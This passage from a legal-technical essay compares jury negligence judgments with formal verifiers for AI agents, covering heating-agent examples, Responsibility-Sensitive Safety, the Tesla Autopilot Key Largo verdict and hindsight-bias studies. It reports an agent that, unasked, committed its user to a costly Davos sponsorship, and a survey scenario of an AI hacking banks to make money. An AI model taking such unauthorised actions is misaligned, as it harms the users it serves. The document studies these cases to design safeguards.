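The $20,000 figure depends on which losses the designers count. It might cover only repairs and belongings. If they add the tenant's distress and her weeks in a hotel, the loss might be $30,000 and the expected extra loss $300, so a delay costing $250 would no longer be too expensive. They also have to decide whether to count harm from the cold itself, which could make an elderly tenant ill even if no pipe bursts.

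Measuring harm by market prices creates a further difficulty. In a building whose tenants own less, a flood might cost only $5,000, which makes the expected extra loss $50. The agent could then install an update there on a night when it would have to wait in the richer building. A jury can reject that reasoning, but a verifier that measures harm by market value will apply it every time.

The list of precautions can matter even more. If postponing costs $250 and the verifier's only options are heating on or heating off, it approves the shutdown. But the caretaker could have drained the exposed pipe for $40, which would have removed the added risk, and leaving out a $40 precaution against a $200 loss is careless. The tenant's lawyer could point this out after a flood, but the designers have to think of it beforehand and estimate its effect. Ten optional precautions already make 1,024 combinations.

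### How broadly to describe the risk

Some courts decide proximate cause by asking whether the harm was foreseeable, while others ask whether it was among the risks that made the conduct wrongful. The two tests usually give the same result, because the harms a reasonable person would foresee are what make conduct careless. Both tests require a description of the harm, and changing the description can change the result.

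Two British cases from the 1960s show that the outcome of a claim can depend on how the court describes the foreseeable risk. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one into the hole, and it exploded and burned him. A burn from the lamp was foreseeable but an explosion was not. The House of Lords treated the injury as a burn and allowed the claim. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover reacted chemically, and shortly afterwards the liquid erupted and burned a man nearby. The Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash and rejected his claim. If the judges had described the risk as "burns from hot liquid", he would probably have won.

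The same problem appears in a verifier if its specification ignores improbable harms. Suppose it ignores any harm whose probability the action raises by less than one in 10,000. The shutdown raises the probability of a flood by one in 100, but the world model could divide that flood into 200 equally likely scenarios, according to which room the water enters, when, and what it ruins. The shutdown then raises the probability of each scenario by only one in 20,000, so the verifier ignores them all. Adding up the expected losses avoids this problem because the total stays the same however finely the model divides the harm. A verifier that does this does not need a foreseeability test for harms that the model contains.

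The designers still have to decide which harms to include in the model. A model of pipes and temperatures assigns no probability to the tenant colliding with a cyclist on her way to a warm café, or to water reaching the lift controls and trapping a neighbour. Omitting the collision matches the legal limit, but omitting the lift failure probably doesn't, since a court could well find that damage to the electrics was a foreseeable result of a burst pipe. A court applies this limit to one injury that has already happened, whereas the designers have to apply it to every possible injury in advance, and any harm they don't think of gets zero probability.

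### Agents that choose their own means

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that foreseeability is especially hard to apply to language model agents. A developer cannot predict which false statement a model will make in response to a new input, and a user cannot predict the steps an agent will take to carry out a loose instruction. If neither can foresee how the harm will occur, Yao says, proximate cause no longer meaningfully limits liability.

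One of Yao's examples is a case the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay that, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

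Hardly anyone would have foreseen that particular sponsorship, but anyone might have foreseen that an agent with the power to negotiate could commit its user to something he did not want. The legal scholar Anat Lior argues more generally that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class even if individual failures are not. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it doesn't settle how to divide fault between the developer and the user.

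That objection is weaker against a verifier, which does not have to divide fault. Its difficulty is choosing a class that is neither too broad nor too narrow. "The agent may do something harmful" is foreseeable before every action, so it gives no reason to block one rather than another. "The agent may agree to a payment" is more useful because it suggests a precaution, such as asking the user before any payment above a set amount. The right level of generality for a written condition seems to be the one at which somebody can act on the risk.

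Yao's own proposal works at roughly this level. It is a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, with four requirements:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and gets the user's confirmation before taking it.
- It shows its sources and its uncertainty when it gives advice that people may rely on.
- It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
- The developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident logs.

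An action is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, is financially material or has legal consequences. Yao notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for permission before some operations, but that they ask based on technical risks rather than legal or financial ones.

A program can check whether a confirmation came before a payment, but it cannot identify which payments are "financially material" until somebody names a sum. Actions that affect third parties are harder still to specify, because every change to the heating affects the tenants. If an agent had to ask the caretaker about each adjustment, he would soon approve them without reading. Yao therefore asks for checks on the agent's course that are proportionate to foreseeable risks, which reintroduces the reasonable-person standard. The proposal still makes the task smaller, because types of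 action are easier to list than all the harms that might follow from them.

### A rule for railway crossings

Judges have also tried to set the standard of care in advance. The most famous attempt is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Company v. Goodman* (1927). Nathan Goodman was driving a truck over a railway crossing he knew, in daylight. A railway building hid the track until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour, but a train going at least sixty hit and killed him. His widow sued, and a jury found for her.

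The Court overturned the verdict eleven days after hearing argument. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is near "must stop and get out of his vehicle". He acknowledged that courts generally leave the question of due care to the jury, but wrote that when the standard of conduct is clear, "it should be laid down once for all by the Courts".

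The rule lasted less than seven years, until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* in 1934. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, came to a crossing where a string of box cars blocked his view. He stopped, looked and listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on. A passenger train struck his truck. The lower courts applied *Goodman* and ruled against him without letting the jury decide.

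Justice Benjamin Cardozo reversed that decision. He pointed out that drivers rarely get out at a crossing, and that doing so is often useless and can be dangerous. A train at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so a track that is clear when the driver looks may not be clear by the time he has climbed back in and set off. Pokora might also have had to leave his truck on a side track, where the box cars could roll into it. Cardozo agreed that Goodman's widow should have lost, because her husband had 18 feet in which he could plainly have seen the train. But he limited the Goodman decision and warned against framing rules of conduct without a background of experience.

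A verifier could easily check Holmes's rule that a driver whose view is blocked must get out before crossing. But getting out is a poor proxy for safety. Holmes based the rule on a single accident, and it failed at a crossing with a different layout. Engineers can do better by simulating thousands of crossings and comparing the time a driver needs to return to his seat with the distance a train covers meanwhile. However, a simulation includes only the hazards that someone has put into it. Cardozo's warning against fixing rules without customary conduct as a guide applies especially to AI agents, which have little such conduct behind them.

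Many lawyers have concluded from *Pokora* that nobody can reduce reasonable care to rules. In *Juries, Social Norms, and Civil Justice*, Solomon (2014) thinks they read too much into the case. He suggests that Holmes may simply have chosen a bad rule, and that Cardozo may also have been unhappy with contributory negligence, which denied compensation to an injured person who was even slightly careless. Solomon adds that courts use rules to decide what is reasonable in other areas, such as police searches and competition law.

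### Rules, standards and deliberate vagueness

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that the choice between Holmes's approach and Cardozo's depends partly on cost. A rule usually costs more to create, while a standard such as "reasonable care" costs more to use, because people must work out what it requires before they act and a court must do so again afterwards. People are also more likely to comply with a rule if learning what it requires costs them little.

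Suppose a detailed rule on winter shutdowns costs $50,000 to draft and $1 each time a landlord applies it, while a standard costs $1,000 to enact and $500 in legal advice per application. The rule becomes cheaper overall after about a hundred decisions, and an agent that runs 2,000 buildings makes more than that on its first evening.

Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed the law should be, since a rule can be complicated and a standard can be simple. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) again distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content when they issue it, whereas a court gives a standard its content after people have acted. By this definition, anything a verifier checks is a rule, because its content must be set before the action. The designers can choose how complicated to make it, but they cannot leave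 it for a court to complete later.

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues described a drawback of turning legal standards into written conditions. Lawmakers often leave terms open on purpose, because they may be able to agree on the word "reasonable" but not on a number, they cannot foresee every situation, and they expect courts to fill in the details as cases arise. But a program has to do something definite in each case, so if a term is still undefined when it reaches the programmer, the programmer ends up defining it.

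Suppose a housing law requires "adequate" heating because the parties that passed it could not agree on a temperature. The engineer who programs the agent has to enter one. If she enters 16°C, she has settled the political dispute in favour of the landlords, perhaps without knowing about the dispute. She also has to settle cases that a court might never see, such as how warm a flat must be while its tenant is away.

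An agent can still leave some hard cases to a person by asking before it acts. This restores part of the flexibility of a standard such as reasonable care, but unlike a court, the person has to answer quickly, without hearing opposing arguments or knowing how things will turn out.

### Learned specifications and several candidates at once

Someone who wants a verifier for reasonable care might reply that a specification can be precise without anyone writing out what reasonable care requires. Developers could collect people's judgments about what is careless, train a model to predict them, and have the verifier check each action against that model. Or they could assign probabilities to several candidate specifications, much as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for ambiguous terms.

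Jury verdicts would be poor training data for a model of reasonable care. They cover only cases in which harm occurred, and the jurors knew about the harm when they judged the risk. Developers would do better to ask people to judge invented cases without telling them the outcome. The verifier would then prove that the agent satisfies the model trained on those answers, including any mistakes the model has learnt.

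Holding several candidates avoids having to choose a single definition. Suppose the designers are unsure which losses count as harm and assign these probabilities:

| Candidate specification | Probability | Expected extra loss from the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Counts repairs and belongings | 60% | $200 |
| Also counts distress and time away from home | 30% | $300 |
| Also counts illness from the cold | 10% | $1,000 |

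If postponing the update costs $250, a verifier that uses only the most probable candidate permits the shutdown. The average expected loss is 0.6 × $200 + 0.3 × $300 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $310, so a verifier that uses the average blocks it. If postponing costs $400, the verifier that uses the average permits the shutdown, but one that permits it only if it passes under all three candidates still blocks it. Somebody has to choose among these methods, and the choice can matter as much as the definition of harm.

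A few weeks of temperature readings can show that the loft insulation is missing, and the verifier can adjust the probabilities it assigns to theories of the building. But only people's judgments bear on whether a tenant's distress ought to count, so the designers have to decide whose judgments to collect.

The reply therefore answers the claim that a program needs one sharp definition of every term, but not Kroll and colleagues' worry about who makes the choice. Perhaps the best use for several candidate definitions is to find the cases that need a human decision. The agent acts when they all agree and asks the caretaker when they don't. If they disagree about 5% of decisions, an agent in charge of 2,000 buildings would ask roughly 100 questions a night.

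### Juries as a source of community norms

The usual argument for leaving breach to a jury is that reasonableness depends on the facts and on social norms, and that ordinary people know those norms. Solomon disputes several assumptions behind this view: that jurors are good at identifying norms, that weighing all the circumstances works better than looking at a few factors, that it helps to see only one case, and that a group judges better than one person.

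His main concern is that people should be able to know in advance what the law requires of them, which is hard when each jury decides for itself. Suppose 60% of juries would call a particular shutdown careless. If two landlords did the same thing and went before separate juries, they would get opposite verdicts 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. Defenders of juries have better evidence on jurors' competence. According to Solomon, they have shown that judges and juries agree in most cases, and that juries side with plaintiffs less often than judges do.

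A verifier removes the inconsistency between cases because it treats the same inputs in the same way. For the same reason, if its rule is wrong, it repeats the mistake in every building, while a bad jury verdict affects only the parties to one case.

### How people divide the blame for an AI's mistake

Two studies from 2026 give some idea of the judgments a jury, or a specification trained on lay opinion, would draw on when an AI system causes harm. In November, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) published an experiment with 199 American participants recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented incidents: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. Participants divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. After learning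 that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, they divided the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention check in both cases, 69, or 36%, had blamed the AI itself in at least one of them. Three participants happened to start with the same division in the manuscript case but removed the AI in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
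|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

A gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. B increased the other three shares in proportion. C increased the victim's and the user's shares and reduced the deployer's. If the loss were $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of the fault, the victim would be entitled to $90,000 under A, $88,000 under B and $75,000 under C.

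Nguyen and colleagues call it "leakage" when the AI's blame ends up with the victim or the user. Leakage occurred in 73% of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, if one assumes that the deployer should have absorbed all of that blame, a view the researchers discuss but do not firmly adopt. If one allows for a proportional increase like B's, the figure falls to 27%. In those responses, the victim or the user took on more than a proportional share once the AI was removed from the list.

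Participants also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had contributed to the harm and whether it had a duty and the ability to prevent it. These answers predicted the order of blame fairly well. With the AI removed, the party that ranked higher on these questions received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. The answers predicted the size of the shares much less well. Parties with identical answers received shares within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance. A specification trained on such data might learn which party is more at fault, but would have little basis for estimating how much more.

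In the last stage, some participants learned about legal thresholds, such as a rule that a victim who is 50% at fault receives nothing, and a live calculator showed them the payments their percentages would produce. Only 10 of 258 responses moved across a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that did not learn of one. Some participants who crossed one seem to have bent the facts to fit. One cut a victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave nearly the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, the level at which it might also have to pay the user's share, after assuming a promise about data safety that the scenario did not mention.

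*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. In the basic scenario, a user asks an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated both from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 80 and the user 42 for causing the harm, and the AI 68 and the user 38 for being able to foresee it.

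The ratings depended heavily on who chose the hacking. When the user ordered the hacking, people rated him as more of a cause than the AI, by 82 to 62. In another experiment, an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks. The person scored over 90 as a cause, compared with about 80 for an AI that made the same decision.

A further experiment added the developer. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks and released it anyway, and in the other it had skipped the tests. Participants judged the developer about equally harshly in both. When it had ignored the test result, they thought it could foresee the harm better than the user who had ordered the hacking. Carro and Lagnado note that this may be general foresight that the system could attack banks, rather than foresight of this particular attack. If so, participants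 with no legal training described the risk at the level of generality that Lior recommends.

The last experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. The user's request was the same as in the basic scenario, but his average rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, and for foreseeability from 42 to 18. The drop is large, though the ratings came from separate groups of participants. Whether people think a user could have foreseen a harm may therefore depend on how many components a lawyer or survey mentions.

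In both studies, people read short stories and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and reach a verdict together. Deliberation might reduce some of the differences, but it would not help developers who train a specification on individual answers. Those developers would have to decide whether to list the AI as a party and how to describe its parts, and these decisions would affect what the model learns about fault.

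### Statutes, custom and insurance

Solomon proposes a middle way between open-ended verdicts and detailed rules made by judges. Courts would start from presumptive rules based on outside evidence of what a community expects: its statutes and regulations, its customs, and its markets, including the market for liability insurance. This approach suits a verifier better than imitating a jury, because much of the evidence exists in writing before anyone acts. For the heating, that evidence might be the minimum temperature in the housing code, the boiler manufacturer's instructions and an insurance policy that requires the heating to stay on in a frost.

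Custom is the least reliable of these. Hand was willing to let it decide whether a bargee had to sleep aboard, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs that went to sea without working radios, he held that a whole industry may lag behind what care requires. Companies that run heating agents might all install updates on the night of their release because that is the default setting. An insurer that pays for the floods has a reason to find out whether the practice is safe, so the conditions in its policies may be a better starting point for the agent's rule than what other landlords do.

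## Driving under a formal safety rule and before a jury

Driving allows a direct comparison of the two methods, because engineers have written a driver's duty of care as a formula, and juries still judge crashes that involve driving software. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical interpretation of that duty, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driving technology.

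The three researchers wanted a formula because road tests alone would take too long. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and the researchers aimed for once in a billion hours. To demonstrate that rate on the road, test cars would have to drive roughly 30 billion miles, and start again whenever a programmer changed the planning software.

Under RSS, the car should never cause an accident, and it should allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The specification could not be "no accidents", because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop its neighbours from driving into it. The heating agent cannot meet "no flat may flood" for the same reason.

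### The minimum following distance

The simplest part of RSS covers one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard without warning. The rear car takes a moment to react, speeds up during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the car ahead. The minimum safe gap is

d = max{0, v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2b) − v₂² / (2c)},

where

- v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car;
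- ρ is the rear car's response time;
- a is its greatest acceleration during that time;
- b is the weakest braking it will apply afterwards;
- c is the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, about 45 miles an hour, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres before it brakes, reaching 21 m/s. It then needs another 21² / 8 = 55.125 metres to stop, while the front car needs only 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

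If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front. Each stretch of driving starts with a safe gap. If the gap becomes unsafe, the response either restores it or stops the car before a collision, so the next stretch also starts safely. A verifier can therefore check the current gap and the car's response to it without simulating the rest of the journey.

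The guarantee holds only if the front car never brakes harder than c and never reverses, and the rear car measures speeds and distances correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rules to several lanes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and prove that if every road user followed them, no collisions would occur.

### Who chooses the numbers

The proof doesn't determine the parameters. At 20 m/s, the minimum gap grows from 40 to 45 metres if the front car might brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, and to 65 metres if it might stop instantly. With cars five metres long, a lane moving at that speed can carry about 1,590 cars an hour at the smallest gap, 1,430 at the middle one and 1,020 at the largest.

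Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, because the values define what every driver may assume about the others. The values could differ for humans and machines, and for dry and icy roads. A regulator who chooses 8 instead of 10 makes the kind of trade-off described by Judge Hand's formula. The lane carries about 160 more cars an hour, but the guarantee fails when somebody brakes harder than 8. RSS has no separate terms for the probability of a crash, its severity or the burden of avoiding it. It also doesn't rank accidents, so it would not settle the earlier case of the car that steered into a fence to avoid a worse collision.

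After a collision, a road user is responsible under RSS if it failed to make the proper response. This test is closer to breach than to causation, and it can leave nobody in the collision responsible. Suppose a yellow car follows a red car at a safe distance. The red car swerves at the last moment around a stationary blue car that was hidden from the yellow one, and the yellow car hits the blue car. The yellow car was allowed to assume that the red car was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The red car broke the rules but hit nothing, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether one can blame it. A court using the but-for test could blame it, because the yellow car would have stopped in time if the red car had braked properly.

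### From RSS to an industry standard

Researchers have since checked the central proof by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises the following distance in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, and the proof also applies to code that engineers can run in a simulator. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, but does not attempt to formalise traffic law in general, which contains many rules unrelated to distance.

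The industry has also agreed on a more modest standard than a shared formula. In 2022 the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards, published IEEE 2846. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models. According to IEEE's working group, the standard does not cover errors in perception or prediction, or guarantee the safety of the whole system.

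IEEE 3321, a companion guide to the standard from April 2025, describes how developers can find and validate values for the assumptions. An amendment of May 2026 adds scenarios and types of road user to the standard. IEEE (2026) lists eight companies with active votes in the group: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Membership does not mean a company's cars use RSS or any other particular formula. But developers of driving software now have a written starting point for deciding what is foreseeable, which courts usually settle one accident at a time.

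### A crash in Key Largo

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, a set of driver-assistance features that steered the car and limited its speed to 45 miles an hour on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone, reached down for it, and drove through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction. His car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and pushed it into two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

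Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence both sides gathered before the trial. McGee had told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and wasn't looking. Data from the car showed that it had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but had not sounded a warning or applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the impact and gave only a visual alert.

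The logs also showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. A lockout lasted only until the end of the drive, so he often pulled over, put the car into park and set off again with Autopilot on, which took him two and a half minutes on average. On his last trip, he had already been locked out once and was one warning away from a second lockout.

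### What each side said had caused it

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. McGee conceded that driving safely was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. Pressing the accelerator had overridden the cruise control, and the screen had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. Tesla also argued that no car of that model year could have avoided the crash. Its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo. The judge, Beth Bloom, admitted the night-time tests but excluded the daytime ones as too different from the crash.

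The plaintiffs named several precautions that Tesla had not taken. It could have kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere. Tesla could also have made the car warn or brake when it detected an obstacle, and could have suspended inattentive drivers for a week, not just for the rest of a drive.

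The weekly suspension raised an awkward but-for question because it would have changed McGee's behaviour long before the crash. The plaintiffs' engineer argued that if McGee had carried on as before, he would probably have been without Autopilot that day, and if the threat of losing it had made him more careful, he would probably have been watching the road. Bloom thought this reasonable enough for a jury to hear, and noted that Tesla had since introduced such a policy. However, the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot too. A verifier would need a world model that predicted how a lockout rule affects a driver's attention weeks later to settle this in advance.

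The plaintiffs did not have to rule out that possibility. Under Florida law, they needed evidence that a defect was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in the injuries, a phrase that Massachusetts has dropped from most negligence cases. An injury can have several such factors, so McGee's carelessness did not by itself clear Tesla of liability. Bloom sent the claims about design and warnings to trial and dismissed those about manufacturing and misrepresentation.

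### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, after deliberating for less than a day, eight jurors found Tesla partly liable, assigning 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that they blamed Tesla's technology for letting McGee take his eyes off the road and then failing to warn him that the road was ending.

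The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that the jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, and that Tesla's third came to $42.6 million. (Tesla's later motion gives $42.3 million.) The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee was not a defendant. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled, so the verdict did not require him to pay the other two thirds.

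The result in the Key Largo case might have been different with another victim. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot involved a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. The people hurt in Key Largo had not chosen to use Autopilot or misused it.

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. In its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025), Tesla repeated that McGee was the sole cause and argued that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded against it. Michigan Public (2025) calculated that such a limit would reduce the total to $172 million. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported.

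The case is now before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the court in July that the verdict could stifle innovation, and an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied in September that liability encourages safer products. On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside, according to *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026).

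### The jury's questions and the formula

With the parameters used above, a car travelling at 62 miles an hour needs a gap of 117 metres from a stationary vehicle in its path. At 45 miles an hour, the speed Autopilot would have kept to, it needs about 66 metres. Both distances are within the range of the collision-warning system, which according to the owner's manual was up to 525 feet (160 metres). The visual alert came 1.65 seconds before impact, when the Tahoe was about 46 metres away.

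An engineer can use the formula to work out, before any crash, when a self-driving car must brake for a parked one. The formula assumes, but does not show, that the sensors of a 2019 Tesla could reliably recognise the side of a dark Tahoe at 117 metres.

RSS would also make the Model S responsible for the collision, since the parked Tahoe had no proper response to make. But nobody at the trial blamed the Tahoe. The parties disagreed about how to divide responsibility between the driver and Tesla. RSS treats a car and its driver as a single road user, so it has no counterpart to the jury's 33%.

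Driver inattention enters the formula through the response time, ρ. If the car relies on its driver to brake, ρ has to include the time he takes to look up. With a response time of four seconds and no acceleration, the minimum gap at 62 miles an hour is about 207 metres, so even a warning at the system's full range of 160 metres would have come too late. The response time is hard to choose because nobody can put a firm upper limit on how long a driver will search for a phone.

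Some of the plaintiffs' other complaints could be written as formal conditions, though this rule does not cover them. A program can easily check that the car is on a limited-access road before letting the driver turn on Autopilot. General Motors' Super Cruise already had such a restriction, and in 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had recommended that manufacturers confine these systems to the conditions for which they were designed. Tesla replied that industry guidance in 2019 left that decision to the driver. The obstacle was therefore the disagreement between Tesla and its critics about whether the car should enforce the condition, not the difficulty of formalising it.

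Tesla's marketing is harder to write into a rule for the car. McGee thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had suggested that drivers might soon make the car less safe by intervening, although there is no evidence that McGee heard this. Jurors could consider the name, the advertising and a manual that drivers had to find on a touchscreen. A following-distance rule has no variable for what the company calls its product or what the driver believes about it.

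The jury could not prevent the crash, and its verdict came more than six years later. The verdict does not specify a braking distance, a number of lockouts or a list of permitted roads, so Tesla's engineers must guess which changes would satisfy the next jury. RSS gives them a minimum safe distance for every speed and applies the same rule to every car.

A regulator can combine some strengths of both by studying many crashes before it asks for a change. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, investigated about two million Teslas and counted 467 incidents, 13 of them fatal, in *Autopilot System Driver Controls*. Tesla responded to the agency's findings with a recall that still did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads.

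### Systems without lanes or brakes

RSS depends on features of road traffic that are missing from much of what AI agents do. Positions, speeds and accelerations describe most of what matters for a collision, and physics limits how quickly they can change. People agree on what a collision is, and a car can usually brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still need 26 definitions, and they had to replace the simple distances with sets of possible paths for car parks, which have no lanes.

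The heating agent could use the same method, because a pipe takes time to freeze. Suppose an exposed pipe is at 10°C and cools by at most 2°C an hour with the heating off. After the boiler restarts, the pipe may keep cooling at that rate for another hour and a half. If the agent restarts the boiler before the pipe drops below 3°C, the pipe stays at or above freezing, so the update can take up to three and a half hours. Like the following distance, this margin depends on its assumptions, which here are about the weather and whether the boiler restarts on command.

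An agent that negotiates by email has no such margin. A single message can commit its user to any sum, and the agent cannot withdraw it once the other side has accepted. Yao's requirement that the user confirm such actions first helps only if the user reads what he confirms. A user who has come to trust the agent may approve a bad contract without reading it, much as McGee reached for his phone. The plaintiffs' simplest proposal, to restrict the system to the settings it was designed for, is also harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, because somebody would first have to define those settings.

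## What knowledge of the outcome adds and how it distorts judgment

The Key Largo jurors knew that a young woman had died in the crash when they judged decisions Tesla had made before it. Roese and Vohs (2012) note that the law of many nations allows a court to judge a defendant only on what he could reasonably have known when he acted.

People find later knowledge hard to set aside. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, once one knows it happened. For example, a juror who hears about a flood may put the earlier risk at 10% instead of 3%. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when one knows how likely that result was. A juror with this bias may accept the 3% figure but call the shutdown careless only because the pipe burst.

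*Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (Rachlinski, 2000) describes an early experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them that the British had won, told others of a different result, and asked how likely each result had seemed beforehand. Students rated the result they had heard as more probable than the other students did. Those who heard of a British victory probably concluded that good weapons matter more in such wars than knowledge of the terrain. They could try to ignore the victory, but they couldn't discard that conclusion because they were unaware of having drawn it.

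### A drawbridge in Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight in a negligence case. Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates each listened to a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. No boats used the river in winter, but ice or debris could lodge under the bridge and cause a flood unless an operator raised it. An operator for the winter would cost $100,000 and a flood would cost $1 million, so under the instructions the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

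One group listened to a planning hearing, held before the city had decided whether to hire a bridge operator. The others listened to a trial, in which the city had not hired one and a barge had broken loose in the first winter and lodged under the bridge, causing a flood that damaged a bakery. The same actors gave practically the same evidence in both versions. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had not seen a boat break loose in winter in ten years, while a retired inspector said it had happened four or five times in 40 years.

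The judge told the trial participants to assess the risk based on what the city knew when it made its decision. The judge also told about half of them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events might have turned out differently.

| Version | Participants | Wanted an operator, or held the city liable for not having one |
|---|---|---|
| Planning hearing | 25 | 6 (24%) |
| Trial | 26 | 15 (58%) |
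| Trial with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 14 (56%) |

57% of the trial participants found the city negligent for a choice that 76% of the hearing participants would have made. The warning had no measurable effect.

The risk estimates differed less than the verdicts did. Kamin and Rachlinski report average estimates for participants who decided each way, and these imply an overall mean of about 9% at the hearing and 13% at the trial, which happen to fall on either side of the 10% threshold. Some participants may also have decided first and then picked a number to match. Those who found against the city at the trial gave an average of 18%, and those who wanted an operator at the hearing gave 16%.

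Kamin and Rachlinski list several limits of their study. The participants were students who answered alone, without deliberating. Nobody told the trial groups that the claimant bears the burden of proof, which may have exaggerated the effect. People may also be more inclined to assign blame in a trial than in a planning meeting.

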